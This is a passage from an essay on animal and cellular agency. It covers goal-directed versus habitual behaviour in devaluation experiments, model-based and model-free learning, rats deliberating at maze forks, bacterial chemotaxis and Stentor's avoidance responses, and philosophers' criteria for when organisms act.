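The best case for a difference in kind comes from Matthew Boyle. Steward reports his reading of Aristotle, on which reason is a distinct form of soul rather than one more human power, as different from the soul of other animals as theirs is from a plant's. A dog takes in nourishment, as a plant does, but by smelling food, wanting it and going after it, which is a different way of feeding rather than a plant's way with movement added. Boyle thinks reason likewise builds on animal life and transforms it. A hungry person can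 ask whether to eat now or wait for a friend, and whether to eat meat at all, so even hunger has a different place in a person's life than in a cat's.

The fact that some human beings can't reason doesn't refute Boyle's view, because he is describing what human beings are like when they develop as members of their kind normally do. He argues in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) that the alternative has trouble explaining how a person has one mind. If reason were added to perception and desire that stayed exactly as they are in other animals, it would have to influence them from outside, much as Descartes's soul had to influence the body.

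The gradual development of children doesn't refute Boyle, because a change can happen by small steps and still alter abilities that someone already had. For example, people learn to read gradually, but once they have learned, they can't see a shop sign as only shapes anymore. The crows don't refute Boyle either, because Boyle can accept that animals solve problems and still deny that they think about their reasons as reasons.

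Frankfurt's addicts are a harder case for Boyle. The unwilling addict has reflected on his craving and rejects it, but it drives him to the drug just as it drives the wanton. Reflection has changed what the craving means to him and how he resists it, but apparently not its power to move him. Boyle could reply that the unwilling addict's reason is failing, and that we can't understand this failure without mentioning reason. That seems right about the addict's struggle, but it doesn't show that the craving works differently in him than it would in an animal.

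Steward suspects that the two sides may be talking past each other, because one uses "rational" for a set of powers and the other for a whole form of life. But they do disagree about whether the driver's habitual braking could be the same kind of thing as the cat's stalking. On the transformative picture it couldn't, because the driver can change how he drives if he decides that his reason for braking is poor. This picture is plausible for conduct that, like braking, responds to a person's reasons in this way. It is much less plausible for a reflex catch, a jiggling foot or a craving that no argument weakens, so it doesn't hold for everything people do.

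On either view, the cat can still be acting. If the difference between cats and people is one of degree, the cat has part of what people have. If it is one of kind, the cat's stalking may be complete as a cat's action, and calling it less than "full" only means that the cat can't ask whether its reasons are good.

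## Experiments on goals, habits and deliberation

A cat that can't ask whether its reasons are good may still stalk birds in order to catch them, or it may stalk them only because the sight of something small and fluttering triggers stalking. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in a garden, where stalking sometimes catches a bird. Experimental psychologists tell such explanations apart by changing what an action leads to, or how much the animal wants the result, and seeing whether the action changes too.

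### Two criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the animal knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome and that it wants that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

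Suppose a rat presses a lever for food. If it presses because it believes pressing produces food, it should stop once pressing prevents food. If it presses because it wants the food, it should press less after the food loses its appeal. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed when it changes in these ways. A habit, in their sense, is a learned response that a situation triggers and that persists when its outcome has lost its value.

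In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) wanted strict criteria for attributing beliefs and desires to animals because people explain behaviour this way so readily that they may do it even for a sunflower turning to the light. Evolution has also fitted animals to their surroundings, so their behaviour will look sensible in natural conditions even when it involves no beliefs. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that experimenters have to create unnatural conditions in which the usual response no longer benefits the animal.

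Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected that no single experiment can refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because one can always revise some other assumption. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson agreed and gave an example of how a rat might fail the test for the wrong reason. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that rats trained to work for sugar solution while hungry change how much they work for it when they are thirsty instead, but only if they have already had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, a rat presumably hasn't learned what the solution is worth to it when it is thirsty. So if an animal's behaviour doesn't change, the experimenter may have failed to change what it wants.

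### A food cup that runs away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) trained 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, to eat from a cup in a narrow runway. He then attached the cup to a device that tracked the chick and moved the cup in the same direction. For 20 chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so walking 10 centimetres towards it widened the gap by 10. These chicks had to walk away from the cup to eat. If a chick started 10 centimetres from the cup and walked 10 centimetres away, the cup moved 20 and caught up with it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking further than usual.

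Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and a minute to reach the cup in each trial. For half of each group only the cup moved, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks that only had to walk further reached the cup on 99% of trials when it moved alone and 94% when their surroundings moved too. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup reached it on 35% and 22% of trials, and many were still chasing it away on the last day. When Hershberger then kept the cup still, every group succeeded on at least 96% of trials, so weakness or lack of hunger doesn't explain the earlier failures.

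A chick that approached food because it believed that approaching would get it food should have stopped approaching. Allen and Bekoff suggested that getting food about 30% of the time might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson replied with a pigeon that had learned that a small light signalled food, and pecked at the light although it didn't need to peck to get the food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The light no longer signalled food, so after a while the pigeon stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, getting food without pecking should have discouraged it from pecking, but it made the pigeon start again.

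That is a good answer about the pigeon, but it is less clear that the chicks went through the same cycle. When only the cup moved, every chick that had to walk away from it improved at first and then got worse, but Hershberger explains this differently. A piece of glitter tape marked the spot where chick and cup would meet, and the chicks first learned to walk to the tape and then turn round to eat. Later they began turning too early, and as soon as they turned to the cup, they chased it away.

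One chick did much better than the others whose surroundings moved, reaching the cup on 54 of its last 60 trials. It moved sideways with its head up, apparently watching for a piece of tape above the cup, and lowered its head when the tape was in front of it. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup like the rest, then gave up and went back to sidestepping. It had found a way to get the food without learning to reverse its ordinary approach.

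Hershberger thought that a chick selects something to see looming larger and its legs automatically do whatever normally makes that happen, so he didn't conclude that the chicks lacked aims. This is close to what Frankfurt meant by guidance, because when the cup moves half as far as the chick does, the chick keeps walking until it reaches the cup. A chick running after food may therefore be acting in the intermediate sense without being goal-directed in the psychologists' sense. The chicks were also very young and had spent most of their lives in small dark cages, so we can infer little about adult hens from their failure.

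### Making the food worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson changed how much the outcome was worth to the animal, whereas Hershberger had changed what approaching led to. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then they made some rats ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free food, so that each rat came to dislike one of the two. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but no food came out.

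The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. All the rats had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so the illness alone can't explain the difference. No rat had pressed the lever and received a food it already disliked. The rats seem to have combined two things they had learned on separate occasions: that pressing produced this food and that this food was now disgusting.

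The final step must leave out the food, because otherwise a rat could learn during the test that pressing now produces something nasty. In *Stimulus control of habits*, a 2023 study, experimenters made some rats ill after they ate sugar pellets and gave others a harmless injection. The two groups pressed about equally when pressing produced nothing, but the rats that had been ill pressed less when it produced pellets again. They had disliked the pellets all along, but this affected their pressing only when the pellets reappeared.

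Christopher Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses pressed less after he devalued the food, but rats trained with 500 did not. The pressing looked the same after either amount of training, and only the devaluation test showed that it depended on the food's value in the first group but not in the second.

Later experiments showed that long training doesn't always produce habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) points out that rats that can choose between two responses during training stay goal-directed even after extensive training. Whether habits form also depends on how the rats earn their food. Devaluation usually has more effect on rats that get more food by pressing faster than on rats that have to wait for the next pellet however fast they press. One explanation is that the second group has less chance to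 notice how its food depends on what it does.

This sense of "habit" is narrower than the ordinary one. The driver's braking at a red light may be automatic and still goal-directed, because he wouldn't brake if a police officer waved him through. Philosophers who argue from ordinary habits and psychologists who induce habits in rats are therefore often discussing different kinds of behaviour.

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) gave a version of the test to children aged one to four. The children learned to touch pictures on a screen to see short cartoon clips. The experimenters then showed one clip repeatedly to make it less attractive, and afterwards let the children touch the pictures without any clips playing. The older children touched the picture for the overused clip less than the other one, but the youngest, who were under about two, didn't. The youngest may have touched the pictures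 from habit, or they may not have learned which picture went with which clip, in which case they couldn't have adjusted whichever clip they preferred. The experiment suggests that children, whom Aristotle treats as a single class, change in an important way well before they can explain or defend what they do.

### Stored values and computed values

Many researchers describe the difference between a rat that adjusts and one that doesn't in terms of two ways of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for each action, based on how much reward the action has brought in the past. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out its value when needed.

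Suppose pressing a lever produces food half the time, and the food is worth 10. A press is worth 0.5 × 10, or 5, on average, and after enough training both learners value it at 5. An experimenter then makes the food worthless while the learners are away from the lever, and tests them without giving them any food.

The model-free learner still has 5 stored for pressing, because nothing has happened at the lever to change it. After each press it moves the stored value part of the way towards what it has just received, according to the rule

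new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value).

With a learning rate of 0.1, the first press without food lowers the value from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (0 − 5) = 4.5, and the second lowers it to 4.05. After ten presses it is still about 1.74. The model-based learner multiplies the chance of food by the food's current value, so it gets 0.5 × 0 = 0 before its first press.

Both learners eventually stop pressing because the lever no longer produces food, and so would a learner whose food was still worth 10. Gradual stopping alone therefore doesn't show how a rat learns, so experimenters have to compare the rat with one for which the food has kept its value. In the table, the model-based learner lowers its estimate of the chance of food at the same rate, from 0.5 to 0.45 to 0.405.

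| Learner and food | Before the first press | After one press | After two presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free, food still worth 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Model-free, food now worthless | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Model-based, food still worth 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.05 |
| Model-based, food now worthless | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model-free learner would also pass the test if the experimenter delivered food during it, because the value it assigns to pressing would stay around 5 when the food was good and fall when the food was worthless. The same thing may have happened in the 2023 rat study when the experimenters reintroduced the pellets.

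The calculation also shows why passing the test doesn't prove a conscious desire. The model-based learner gets from 5 to 0 by multiplication, and a short computer program can do the same without feeling anything. The rat may well feel disgust at the pellets, but the evidence would have to come from something other than its lever pressing, such as how its face and body react when it tastes them. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, a 2014 review, sets out requirements much like those of Heyes and Dickinson but draws a stronger conclusion, that action meeting them expresses mental states. Whether the rat's knowledge and goal amount to a belief and a desire is a further question.

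Habits differ from model-free learning. A model-free learner prefers one action to another because it assigns the preferred action a higher value. If a habit is only a link between a situation and a response, the animal assigns no value to the response. Both would fail the devaluation test, so the test can't show which of them produced the behaviour.

### Trying to create habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported finding in people the effect Adams had found in rats. Volunteers spent either one day or three pressing keys in a brain scanner to earn two kinds of snack, then ate one kind until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, those with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

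De Wit and her colleagues tried to produce this effect in five experiments with a total of 304 people, and failed every time. In the first, 74 Cambridge students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each warning signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then unplugged the electrodes on one wrist, in full view of the student, and counted how often the student still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The last two experiments were similar to Tricomi's, with M&M's and Fritos as the snacks. In all five, people kept making some responses that had become pointless, but those with more training didn't do so more often.

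A few days in a laboratory may not be enough to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form one, and some took as many as 254. People may also form habits quickly but override them when they have time to think. Experiments with time limits support this second explanation, because people give the old response under time pressure and the correct one when they have longer to prepare.

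Two larger attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of training. But both groups noticed that most participants hardly adjusted to the change in value, even after one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so effectively that more training adds little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a more mundane explanation. People who have eaten enough M&M's may keep pressing for reasons other than habit, such as wanting some for later, being bored, or thinking a high score will please the experimenter. To make the loss of value harder to ignore, the researchers made one of the two outcomes start costing participants money. They trained 107 students for one day or three and again found no sign that training led to habits. This time, 71 of the students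 clearly adjusted, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. If anything, training had the opposite effect to the one in rats, since 40 of the 52 students trained for three days adjusted clearly, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day.

The students who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant, and some seem to have misunderstood the instructions. The correlation was modest, at about 0.32, and the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it doesn't show that nobody acted from habit. But it undermines the inference that students who kept pressing did so from habit, because pressing for a reward you still want is goal-directed.

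Testing the other criterion hasn't solved the problem. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward, much as in the pigeon's case. They reported that it didn't detect habits either.

Some attempts to induce habits in people have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in daily life, in which more training made them less sensitive to a change in the reward's value. The keenest players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had pressed more and won more. In 2025, *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reported that a different task could produce inflexible responses in about an hour. The researchers had to exclude around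 half the participants in one version and around 30% in another, and they hadn't yet compared the results with people's habits in everyday life.

People probably can form habits in the strict sense, but experimenters can't yet produce them reliably, so we should be careful about how we explain failures on the devaluation test. De Wit and her colleagues point out that someone can keep responding either because the habit is strong or because their ability to act on goals is weak. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder often fail to adjust when an outcome loses its value. Researchers had taken this as evidence of excessive habits, but some of the results fit poor goal-directed control better.

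The human evidence also counts against treating model-free learning as the source of habits. Researchers can use a common laboratory task to estimate how much someone relies on model-based and model-free learning. In two studies that de Wit and her colleagues discuss, people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better when an outcome lost its value, but how much they relied on model-free learning made no difference. In the phone game, model-free learning was even associated with goal-directed behaviour, though this too came from an exploratory analysis.

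### Rats at a choice point

Model-based calculation seems rather like deliberation. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, defines planning as using a model of the environment to simulate the outcomes of future decisions, and treats such simulation as a form of deliberation. If that is right, a rat that works out that pressing a lever is now worth nothing has taken at least a step towards deliberating. The traditional claim that animals act without deliberating would then be false of rats, and probably of many other animals.

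But a rat can pass the devaluation test without simulating anything. In 1993, Peter Dayan described a learner that stores how often each action leads to each result and combines these predictions with what the results are worth now. If pressing the lever leads to food half the time and the food is now worth nothing, the learner multiplies 0.5 by 0. It adapts less well when the route to a result changes. If an experimenter rebuilds part of a maze so that the left arm no longer leads to food, the learner will still predict food there until it has gone through the maze again from the start, even if it has explored the rebuilt part. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues found that people also adjust more easily to a change in rewards than to a change in routes, which suggests that people rely partly on stored predictions.

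Deliberating involves comparing options, and the best evidence that animals do this comes from watching them choose between paths. In the 1930s, psychologists noticed that a rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way and then the other before setting off. They called this vicarious trial and error, because the rat seemed to be trying out the paths in its head.

Adam Johnson and David Redish (2007) recorded activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation, when rats paused at a fork. Many cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers who record from enough of them can work out where the rat is from the activity alone. While the rats ran, the position worked out this way usually matched their real one. But when they stopped at the fork, the activity sometimes corresponded to places farther and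 farther down one arm, and then down the other, as if the rats were running there.

Redish argued in "Vicarious Trial and Error" (2016) that these rats are deliberating, meaning that they imagine where each path leads and evaluate what they would find there. He points out that rats pause more when they know the maze but haven't settled on a route, and less once the route is habitual, as one would expect if they stop deliberating as a habit forms. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish found that some cells in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward, are active both when a rat gets food and when it is at a choice point. The rat might therefore be evaluating the places it imagines.

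The pauses have simpler explanations. A rat may turn its head to see or smell more of each path, like Aquinas's hound sniffing at the roads. Or it may be stuck between equally strong tendencies to take one path or the other, without considering either. These explanations account well enough for the head movements, but not for the neural activity that represents places further along the paths.

A more serious objection is that this activity may be routine. Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that as rats run towards a fork, activity in the hippocampus can switch between the two paths about eight times a second. Rats that run without hesitating don't seem to be deliberating, so representing both paths can't be enough for deliberation. The hippocampus may constantly predict where the rat could go next, whether or not the rat has a decision to make. Redish could reply that deliberation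 uses these predictions when the rat needs them, and that the rat also has to evaluate the paths. That seems possible, but the recordings can't show whether it's true, because brain activity can accompany a choice without helping to make it. Experimenters would have to disrupt the activity that represents the paths ahead, without disturbing the rat's memory or movement, and show that the rat then makes worse choices.

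Activity of this kind may also have more to do with memory than with planning. When rats rest, their hippocampus often replays paths through the maze in quick bursts. Anna Gillespie and colleagues found in 2021 that these replays corresponded to places the rats had visited and didn't predict where they would go next. Replay differs from the activity Johnson and Redish recorded during pauses, so this result doesn't refute them, but it shows that activity representing a path isn't necessarily a plan to take it.

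If Redish is right, a rat that imagines both arms of a maze and goes to the one with more food has at least a simple form of the ability to measure options against each other, which Aristotle reserved for beings with reason. But the rat needn't think of the extra food as a *reason* to go there, and no recording has shown that it can ask whether its desire for food is worth acting on. It would therefore still be on the animals' side of Müller's line.

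## Single-celled organisms and the lower limit of acting

A rat at a fork in a maze can use its brain to represent the paths ahead, but a bacterium finds its way to food without even a nerve cell. If acting doesn't require deliberation, it is hard to say why a single cell shouldn't count as acting. Biologists were already arguing about this in the early twentieth century. According to Lyon (2015), the American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings claimed that the behaviour of the "lower animals" could tell us much about the behaviour of higher animals, including humans. His opponent Jacques Loeb insisted that life was merely physical chemistry.

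### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When all the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, which biologists call a run. When some of them turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new and largely random direction. In uniform surroundings, the cell runs for about a second between tumbles and moves in no consistent direction overall.

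The bacterium tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, which moves it toward food even though it can't aim. Suppose, to simplify, that it can only swim straight up or straight down a gradient, at 20 micrometres a second, and that its runs last an average of 1.2 seconds up and 1 second down. It then covers 24 micrometres on an average run up and 20 on an average run down, a gain of 4 micrometres per pair. After a hundred pairs it is 400 micrometres closer to the source, or 200 times its own length.

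Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed in 1972 that bacteria detect a rise in an attractive chemical by comparing concentrations over time. They quickly mixed swimming bacteria into a solution with more of the chemical. The new concentration was the same everywhere, so there was no gradient to climb, but the bacteria still stopped tumbling for a while. When the concentration suddenly fell, they tumbled more.

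The comparison depends on a fast chemical process and a slow one. When the attractive chemical binds to receptors on the cell's surface, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active and the cell tumbles less. Over the next few seconds, other enzymes attach chemical tags to the receptors, which brings the first enzyme back to its usual activity. The tags therefore reflect the recent concentration, while binding reflects the present one. As the bacterium swims towards the source, the tags lag behind and it keeps tumbling less. If the concentration stops rising, the tags catch up and the cell returns to its usual rate of tumbling.

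### A cell with several ways of avoiding irritation

*Stentor roeseli* is a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism that anchors itself to bits of algae in ponds and beats the hair-like cilia around its wide end to draw in food. In 1906 Jennings described what it did when he repeatedly squirted carmine, a red dye powder, at it. It bent away, then changed the beating of its cilia to push the water back, then contracted, and finally let go and swam off. Other scientists stopped believing this after a 1967 attempt to reproduce it failed. But the experimenters couldn't obtain *S. roeseli*, so they had used a related species that strongly prefers to swim, and it swam off as soon as the dye arrived.

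Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A complex hierarchy of avoidance behaviours in a single-cell eukaryote*, tested the right species, using cells collected from a pond in England. Carmine rarely had any effect, so they used tiny plastic beads in water containing sodium azide, a poison. They released pulses of this mixture near the cell's mouth through a fine glass needle, filmed the cell's response, and usually waited until it seemed to be at rest before the next pulse.

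All four of Jennings's responses appeared, but few cells went through the whole sequence. Many skipped steps or changed the order, and one contracted 20 times after a single pulse. The order was still far from random. In all 44 sequences that ended with the cell letting go, it had contracted first. In 30 of them, it had also bent away or changed the beating of its cilia, which the researchers counted together because the two often occurred at once. When a cell showed one of these milder responses and also contracted, the milder response came first in 40 of 44 cases, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Jennings was right about the typical order, though he hadn't mentioned how much individual cells differ.

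Dexter and colleagues call this a form of decision making, because the cell "changes its mind" about how to respond to similar stimulation. But they admit that the azide may have built up over several pulses, in which case the cells may have responded more strongly to a stronger dose. They also hadn't planned to observe each cell undisturbed beforehand, though the recordings include short stretches before the first pulse. In 10 of 70 such stretches, the cell showed one of the four responses, nearly always a mild one. The evidence that the pulses caused the contractions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they caused all of the bending.

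The data on letting go don't support Science News's description of the result as evidence that single cells can change their minds based on experience. If a cell has the same probability *p* of letting go after each contraction, the proportion of cells still attached after *k* contractions should be (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The observed proportions fit this formula well with *p* = 0.5, so about half the cells were still attached after one contraction, a quarter after two and an eighth after three. On this model, a cell that has contracted five times is no more likely to let go after the next contraction than one that has contracted once. The earlier change from bending to contracting might still depend on what has already happened to the cell.

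### Acting before perceiving

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, argues that organisms can act before they can perceive or represent anything. He repeated most of the argument in a 2010 book, which Pollon (2019) examines in detail in *Agency in the Natural World*. Burge starts with examples he considers inherently active, such as eating, swimming and mating. He thinks that if swimming is something a fish does, it is also something a paramecium does when it beats its cilia. Roughly, these examples are all functioning, coordinated behaviour by the whole organism, and they come from its "central behavioral capacities" and not purely from its subsystems.

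When a paramecium eats, it turns its gullet toward the food, and Burge counts this as something the whole organism does. He doesn't count the movement of proteins through its membrane. He also excludes some useful behaviour of whole animals, such as shivering and sneezing, because it normally comes from peripheral systems. Whether this is clearer than Frankfurt's "guidance by the whole agent" depends on what makes a system central rather than peripheral.

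According to Pollon, Burge can't say what "central" means for a single cell. In animals like us, central processes are roughly those the central nervous system controls. The obvious counterpart in a paramecium is the nucleus, but the nucleus helps to regulate almost everything the cell does, so if it counted as central, all the cell's behaviour would be action. Burge could answer that his examples fix what "action" refers to and that biologists will eventually find out what the examples have in common. Pollon thinks this makes the account trivial, since no discovery could count against it.

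This criticism is a little harsh, since people could recognise gold from samples long before they knew any chemistry. But nobody doubted that the samples were gold, whereas it is doubtful whether a paramecium's eating is an action. Pollon proposes a more testable criterion, that an organism acts when it moves towards the best overall place for it, given several needs that may conflict. Bacteria may well meet it. Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso reported in 1974 that *E. coli* exposed to an attractive and a repellent chemical together moves according to which has the stronger effect.

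### If the water settles where a paramecium goes

Steward doubts that a paramecium beats its cilia in the sense that a person waves an arm. She cites research from the 1920s and 1930s showing that the direction it swims depends on a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. She wouldn't be surprised if a manageable list of such factors predicted nearly all its movements. In that case it would resemble a self-driving car, whose programme and surroundings together determine where it goes. The paramecium would have nothing left to settle, just as she would have nothing left to settle if someone threw her unconscious body off a building. A cow wandering across a field seems different to her, because it makes movements happen that need not have happened in just that way or at just that time.

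The comparison with the falling body is weak. A sack of the same weight and shape would fall the same way, but a dead paramecium doesn't swim at any temperature. Temperature affects the direction a paramecium swims only through the cell's own membrane and cilia. Her comparison with the self-driving car is better, because the car also responds through its own sensors and motors, but it would persuade only people who already agree that such a car doesn't act.

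Predictable behaviour can also be quite flexible. *Attempts to retreat from a dead-ended long capillary by backward swimming*, a study of paramecia in narrow tubes, notes that single-celled organisms often try a different behaviour when an earlier one has failed. It also notes that equations like those for nerve cells describe the voltage changes across a paramecium's membrane. A cell might therefore try several ways out of a tube while following equations that determine which one it tries next.

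Unpredictable behavior doesn't show that a cell is settling anything, either. Koshland and John Spudich found in 1976 that genetically identical bacteria in the same conditions took different lengths of time to return to normal swimming after a change in their surroundings, which they attributed to chance differences in the small numbers of certain molecules in each cell. *Stentor*'s choice between contracting again and letting go also seems random, and Steward doesn't count chance as settling. To apply her criterion to a cell, we would have to distinguish settling from chance, but recordings of the cell's movement would look the same in both cases.

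### Bacteria as agents without thought

Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, defines agency as an organism's overall capacity to respond to affordances, which are what its surroundings offer it, such as food or a way to escape. On this definition, bacteria are agents because they adapt their behaviour to their circumstances too well to be mere machines, though they aren't cognitive agents because they don't respond to rational norms in the open-ended way that thinkers do. Fulda thinks that both sides of the debate about bacteria often wrongly assume that agency requires cognition, which leads one side to conclude that bacteria are mere automata and the other that they think. He regards agency as a matter of degree, with single cells at one end and sophisticated thinkers at the other.

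The most serious objection to Fulda is that receptors and chemical tags already explain how a bacterium climbs a gradient, and natural selection explains why it has such useful machinery. Calling the bacterium an agent that responds to food then seems to add nothing, and it doesn't predict anything the chemistry doesn't. It can also be misleading, since Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, because they resemble ones it can use and so fit the receptor.

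Artificial sweeteners can fool people too, so a mistake of this kind doesn't show that the bacterium isn't pursuing food. Fulda could add that describing the behaviour in terms of food captures a pattern that a purely chemical description misses. Different species of bacteria use different receptors and ways of swimming, but their behaviour usually gets them to places where they can live. This is a reasonable defence of describing bacteria as having goals, but a less successful defence of calling them agents. Roots also grow towards water by different mechanisms in different plants, and many people who would say that the roots grow there for the water would hesitate to say that a plant acts.

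### Four criteria and four cases

A thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, but few people think it acts. The table compares a simple thermostat with a bacterium, *Stentor* and a spider on four possible criteria for acting.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Bacterium | *Stentor* | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its circumstances don't make its movements predictable | Fails | Passes for single tumbles, perhaps only by chance | Passes, perhaps only by chance | Probably passes |
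| It can respond in several ways to the same situation | Fails | Barely passes | Passes | Passes |
| The whole organism coordinates the behaviour | Fails, as it isn't an organism | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
| It learns | Fails | Fails, unless a few seconds' memory is enough | Passes | Passes |

The predictability criterion gives the wrong result for a faulty thermostat. If a loose wire makes it switch on at random, nobody can predict what it will do, but it hasn't become an agent.

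A slightly more advanced heating system can be flexible in a similar way to *Stentor*. Some run a heat pump when the room is cold, switch on an electric heater if the room doesn't warm up, and shut down with a warning if that fails too. Anyone who thinks that having several responses in a typical order is enough for *Stentor* to count as acting must either accept that this system acts too or say what else *Stentor* has.

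Learning is a stricter criterion. According to *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists*, a review of research on single-celled organisms, *Stentor* can learn to ignore a harmless touch, though biologists mostly don't yet know how cells do such things. This is habituation, the simplest kind of learning. Claims that *Stentor* and its relatives can also learn to associate one event with another have repeatedly failed to hold up, as Dexter and colleagues point out. But learning is a poor test of whether a particular movement is an action. A newly hatched spider hasn't learned to walk, yet Frankfurt's contrast between a spider walking and a spider moved by strings applies to it just as well. Learning doesn't seem to be enough for action either, since some household thermostats learn when their owners get up.

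Coordination by the whole organism is the criterion that best fits the clear cases. It explains why a spider's walking differs from the widening of a pupil, and it doesn't exclude newly hatched animals. But it excludes the thermostat only because Burge restricts action to organisms, and this restriction needs a justification. One possible justification is that a bacterium's movements help to keep it alive, whereas a thermostat's operation serves the people it keeps warm. This is a reason to say that the bacterium's behaviour is directed at an end of its own. Until someone answers Pollon's question about what is central in a cell, it is harder to say whether the behaviour is also the bacterium's own *doing*.

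Experiments could settle some of the facts that are still uncertain. For instance, researchers could give *Stentor* the same dose of irritant each time, and wash it away between pulses, to see whether the sequence of responses remains. If it did, there would be better evidence that the cell changes its response when an earlier one fails. Steward could accept this and still ask whether the cell could have responded differently in exactly the same conditions, while Burge would count even a fixed sequence as action if the whole organism coordinated it. They could agree about every movement and still disagree about whether the cell acted, because they have different criteria for action.

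## What mental states undeliberated action implies

Deciding that *Stentor* acts wouldn't settle whether it wants or perceives anything. Aristotle and Aquinas could move more easily from action to mind, because they were discussing voluntary action. Their accounts suggest this argument:

1. A creature acts voluntarily only if the movement has its source in the creature and the creature is aware of what it is after.
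2. The source is a desire, and the awareness is some kind of cognition.
3. Desires and cognitions are mental states.
4. So whatever acts voluntarily has some mental states.

The first premise combines Aristotle's inner source with Aquinas's requirement that the agent have some knowledge of the end. The second comes from Aristotle's explanation of the thirsty dog, which drinks because it wants to and sees the water. Neither mentions deliberation, so the argument applies to the cat as much as to the person with the job offers. The argument is plausible, and it shows why we shouldn't assume that a creature that doesn't deliberate must act mindlessly. But it doesn't help much in finding out which creatures have minds. To know that the cat's stalking is voluntary, we must already know that the cat is aware of the bird, which a sceptic will doubt.

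The argument fails for acting in the broadest sense, since Hyman's boulder acts on the hut and has no mind. It may also fail for the intermediate sense, which requires an end but not awareness of one. If Burge is right that agency comes before representation, a paramecium acts when it eats, even though it doesn't represent its food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, who think that even bacteria are minimal agents. On their view, a bacterium pursues the goal of continuing to exist by regulating its exchanges with its surroundings, but it doesn't represent this goal or any other.

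Some philosophers go further and try to explain all human action without representations. They point to skills like changing gear, where the situation seems to guide the driver. This account is much less convincing for someone who saves money all winter for a trip in July, because nothing around them in January could guide them toward the trip. These philosophers can still accept that people who act have mental states, but they have to explain how those states can be about things that are absent.

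### From perception to reflective judgement

Different kinds of behaviour are evidence of different mental states. A bacterium's receptors respond to the chemicals that touch them, but Burge doesn't count this as perception. He thinks a creature perceives when it can keep track of a thing's own properties while the stimulation it receives changes. As a cat creeps towards a bird, for example, the bird fills more of the cat's view. If the cat can still judge its leap from many positions and in different light by the bird's real size and distance, it is probably perceiving the bird. Perceiving the bird doesn't depend on deliberation, which would also require the cat to think about things it can't see at the moment, such as a second bird in the next garden.

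Jonathan Bennett argues in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that desire is an explanatory concept, so saying that the cat *wants* the bird means that it moves as it does because it has this goal, not just that its movements tend to end at the bird. The evidence for desire is better when the same goal leads to different behaviour as the animal's information changes. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, imagines a hungry dog that believes there is a meaty bone in the next room. It will normally go there, but not if it also believes that it would get a severe shock. A simple drive to approach the smell of meat wouldn't explain why the dog stays put, although that drive and a learned fear of the doorway might. Psychologists therefore use stricter tests, such as making the food worthless to the animal. Deliberation would allow the dog to compare the bone with the shock instead of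 just following the stronger impulse.

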